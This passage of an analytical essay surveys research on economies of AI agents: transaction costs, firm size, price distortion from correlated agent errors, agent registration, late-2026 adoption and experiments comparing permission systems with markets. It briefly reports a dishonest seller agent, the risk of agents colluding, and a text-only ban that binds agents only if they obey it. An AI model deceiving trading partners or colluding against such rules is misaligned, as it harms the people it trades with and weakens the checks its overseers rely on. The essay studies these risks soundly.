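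Shahidi and colleagues expect software agents to be adopted first where people already pay human agents, such as in property and recruitment. They also think adoption will depend on how complicated the principal's preferences are. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. Co-author Andrey Fradkin worked for Amazon when the chapter was written, though the authors present the views in it as only their own.

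Making transactions easier doesn't necessarily make markets work well. When AI made job applications easy to produce, employers received too many to screen properly. Price differences between sellers mostly persisted after the internet made search easier, though many economists had expected them to disappear.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses much of the same theory to explain why firms might grow instead. People communicate slowly and may avoid work when nobody is watching, which makes large organisations hard to run. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can try to remove any incentive to shirk. A firm can also copy an improvement in one agent to all its others. In one model the paper describes, falling organisational costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

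The translation job shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose an outside translator charges $45, finding one and negotiating costs $30, and checking the work and protecting the report costs another $30, for a total of $105. The company's own agent has no suitable glossary, so it would cost $70 to do the job and $30 to supervise, for a total of $100.

| What happens to coordination costs | Outside translator | Company's own agent |
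| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | $45 + $30 + $30 = $105 | $70 + $30 = $100 |
| All of them fall by 90% | $45 + $3 + $3 = $51 | $70 + $3 = $73 |
| All fall by 90% except checking and protection | $45 + $3 + $30 = $78 | $70 + $3 = $73 |

When every coordination cost falls, the work goes to whoever can do it more cheaply, here the outside translator. If a stranger's work remains expensive to check, the company keeps the job. The company would also keep the job in the second case if it could cut the $70 to less than $48 per job by buying a good glossary and copying it to all its agents.

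A forecast of more trade depends not just on cheaper negotiation but also on cheaper ways to check strangers, and on outside agents remaining better at some jobs than a company's own. Fradkin and Krishnan's matched trial of bidding and a central router was too small to show which assigns work better, and it didn't test trade between companies because all its agents belonged to one operator.

### Does market theory apply to agents?

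In standard economic theory, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Hadfield and Koh question whether this would hold if agents did the buying. Agents bring markets closer to the theory by making search easier, but they may not choose what their principals would have chosen.

Some of the agents' mistakes may cancel out. Suppose each of 100 agents misjudges what its principal would pay for a translation, and the errors are typically $10 in a random direction. Their average is typically off by about $1. But if they all use the same model and it overvalues translations by $5, their average stays about $5 too high however many agents join. Prices then stop reflecting what people want, which undermines Hayek's argument for using them. Hadfield and Koh add that a single buyer must be too small to affect the price.

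The weaker assumption seems to be that agents make mistakes independently. In Magentic Marketplace, agents shared a strong tendency to accept the first offer. Hadfield and Koh note that copies of one agent could make the same mistake across many firms, and that automated trading probably worsened the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

An agent's ability to search widely may not make up for misunderstanding the person it represents. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for a partner on people's behalf. The clones can consider an unlimited number of candidates, but each represents its person slightly wrongly. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves. This is a theoretical result about matching, but it suggests that agents could do worse at choosing business partners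 than at buying simple goods such as printer paper.

In another model that Hadfield and Koh cite, agents' mistakes lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall. Hadfield and Koh mostly raise questions instead of making firm predictions, which seems reasonable given how much depends on the kind of mistake.

### Who gets to take part

Hadfield and Koh consider a system for registering agents essential, because people and firms also need a legal identity before they can make enforceable contracts. A registered person or company could be legally responsible for everything each agent does, but the law rarely holds people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or control. Alternatively, an agent could be a legal person, like a corporation, with assets that a court could seize.

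They also expect governments to consider licences for agents in fields such as law and finance, and ask whether some agents would be too dangerous to admit to a market. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues mention outlawing transactions with unregistered agents. Under either policy, agents would need permission to take part before any bidding began.

Private companies could make that decision instead. A few large platforms might each run a closed market, screening agents and charging them for entry. Or agents might trade over an open network that anyone can join, like the web. Closed platforms already have customers and can remove a dishonest seller, while an open network needs many companies to agree on standards and some other protection against fraud.

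Shahidi and colleagues point out that closed platforms don't fully solve the identity problem, because a person can log in and then let an agent take over, or open a new account after a ban. An open system could require proof, such as an iris scan, that each account belongs to a different person, but this only works well if most people join.

At the other extreme, *The Agent Economy* (2026) imagines agents that own assets, have identities independent of any human operator and trade in a "global, permissionless market". Agents would establish trust through reputations recorded on a blockchain, but reputations didn't stop the dishonest car dealer in Agent Bazaar. A buyer would also have nobody to sue if an agent with no operator ran out of money.

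In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) expects agents to operate at four levels, from one company's private system through joint ventures and supply chains to a global network. Separate institutions would write the rules, carry out the work and judge disputes. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the plan would use the foundation's blockchain and token, so the paper is partly promotional.

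### What would prove the forecasts wrong

| Forecast | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- |
| An unplanned agent economy, closely tied to the human one, is the default (Tomašev and colleagues, *Virtual Agent Economies*) | Without new rules, most agent trade stays in systems designed to contain failures |
| Bidding hubs scale better than central registries (Tomašev and colleagues, *Intelligent AI Delegation*) | A registry or router assigns work among very many agents as well as a hub, at no greater cost |
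| Cheaper transactions move firms' boundaries (Shahidi and colleagues) | Agents make transactions much cheaper, but firms make and buy the same things as before |
| Agents could make firms much larger (Hadfield and Koh) | Firms that use many agents buy more from outsiders and don't expand into new industries |
| Agents' mistakes could distort prices (Hadfield and Koh) | Mistakes cancel out even when many agents use the same model |
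| Agents without human operators trade freely (*The Agent Economy*) | Sellers and payment companies continue to require an accountable person or company |

The forecast about firms' boundaries is the hardest to refute, because a shift towards either making or buying would fit it. Miller and Drexler's prediction about software "firms" had the same weakness. It would be more useful to predict whether a particular industry will outsource more or less.

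### Adoption in late 2026

Inside one company, permissions and central assignment fit current practice best, though the permissions are often crude. Auctions that assign work to language-model agents have been research projects, while companies already sell agents that ask for permission or use an AI model to judge their actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. Several ideas prominent in the research were nearly absent from the products, which mostly relied on user approval and AI guardrails.

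Ruan cites a survey in which 35% of enterprises had adopted agentic AI within two years and another 44% planned to, but these figures don't show how much work the agents do or how companies control them. Ruan also cites a survey by Digitate in which 45% of firms already described themselves as semi-autonomous or fully autonomous enterprises. That figure deserves little weight because Digitate sells automation software.

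The argument for a market is stronger between companies, because neither side can give orders to the other's agent. But the infrastructure is at an early stage. American Express's framework had no live integrations in October, and researchers found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test. This suggests that agents from different companies have not yet begun buying from each other on a large scale, although private deals may be hard to see from outside.

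In consumer shopping, agents choose between sellers, but platforms and users control much of what the agents can do. Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse, the shops that work with Muse decide what it may see and do, and ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to approve every purchase. This seems to fit the forecasts in which identity and platforms determine who takes part better than those of a permissionless market.

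On open networks, activity is much easier to find than trade. Moltbook, a social network where agents post messages, attracted more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700 (12%) were active in the first three weeks studied, according to figures Ruan cites. On x402, most of the payments that Ling and colleagues traced were artificial or internal, and confirmed purchases by agents are still tiny.

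Standards bodies, governments and payment operators are working mostly on identity, consent and liability. Examples include NIST's draft, the FIDO Alliance's specifications and India's planned registry of agents. Shahidi and colleagues note that the European Union has extended product liability to software and its updates. These efforts support the prediction that permissions will determine who may trade, but they are weak evidence against markets because a market among strangers needs most of the same measures.

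### The missing comparison

A brief search found no study that compares permissions with a market using the same agents, tasks and attacks. Several experiments come close.

Imas and Krishnan compared ways for agents to trade when each started with one good and wanted another. With barter, fewer than half of the trades succeeded once there were 8 to 12 agents. A central planner did slightly better, and letting agents issue IOUs didn't help much. With money and an exchange, every agent got what it wanted.

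The market beat a weak planner, so the result isn't decisive. The exchange satisfied every agent, which means a solution existed, and a short conventional program that knew what each agent had and wanted could have found it. Prices stayed fixed in the run with eight agents, so price changes can't explain the success there. The central exchange may have helped mainly by saving agents the work of finding each other. The experiment didn't vary what agents had permission to do.

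*Institutional AI* (2026) comes closest to comparing rules with financial incentives. Its agents compete in a simulated market under three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion, or a system of fines and credits. But the ban is only text in the agents' instructions. No software blocks forbidden actions, so the ban works only if the agents obey it, which makes it a much weaker control than a permission.

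In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that had to compete for access to work developed loans and traded votes for access. When an elected agent could allocate access, fewer allocations failed and fewer agents went without access for long periods, but economic differences between agents grew. This is evidence that central authority can help inside an agent economy, though the study doesn't compare a market with a permission system.

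Other studies vary only permissions or only markets. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has no market and compares approving every action, automated review, and rules that users write beforehand. *Diagon* (2026) compares a labour market for agents with having each agent do its own tasks, and varies the market's rules.

A direct test would need to run the same job four ways, with an orchestrator or with bidding, each with and without strict permission checks. Researchers could then measure whether bidding improves the work, whether the checks stop attacks, and whether the checks matter more when agents can hire unfamiliar agents.
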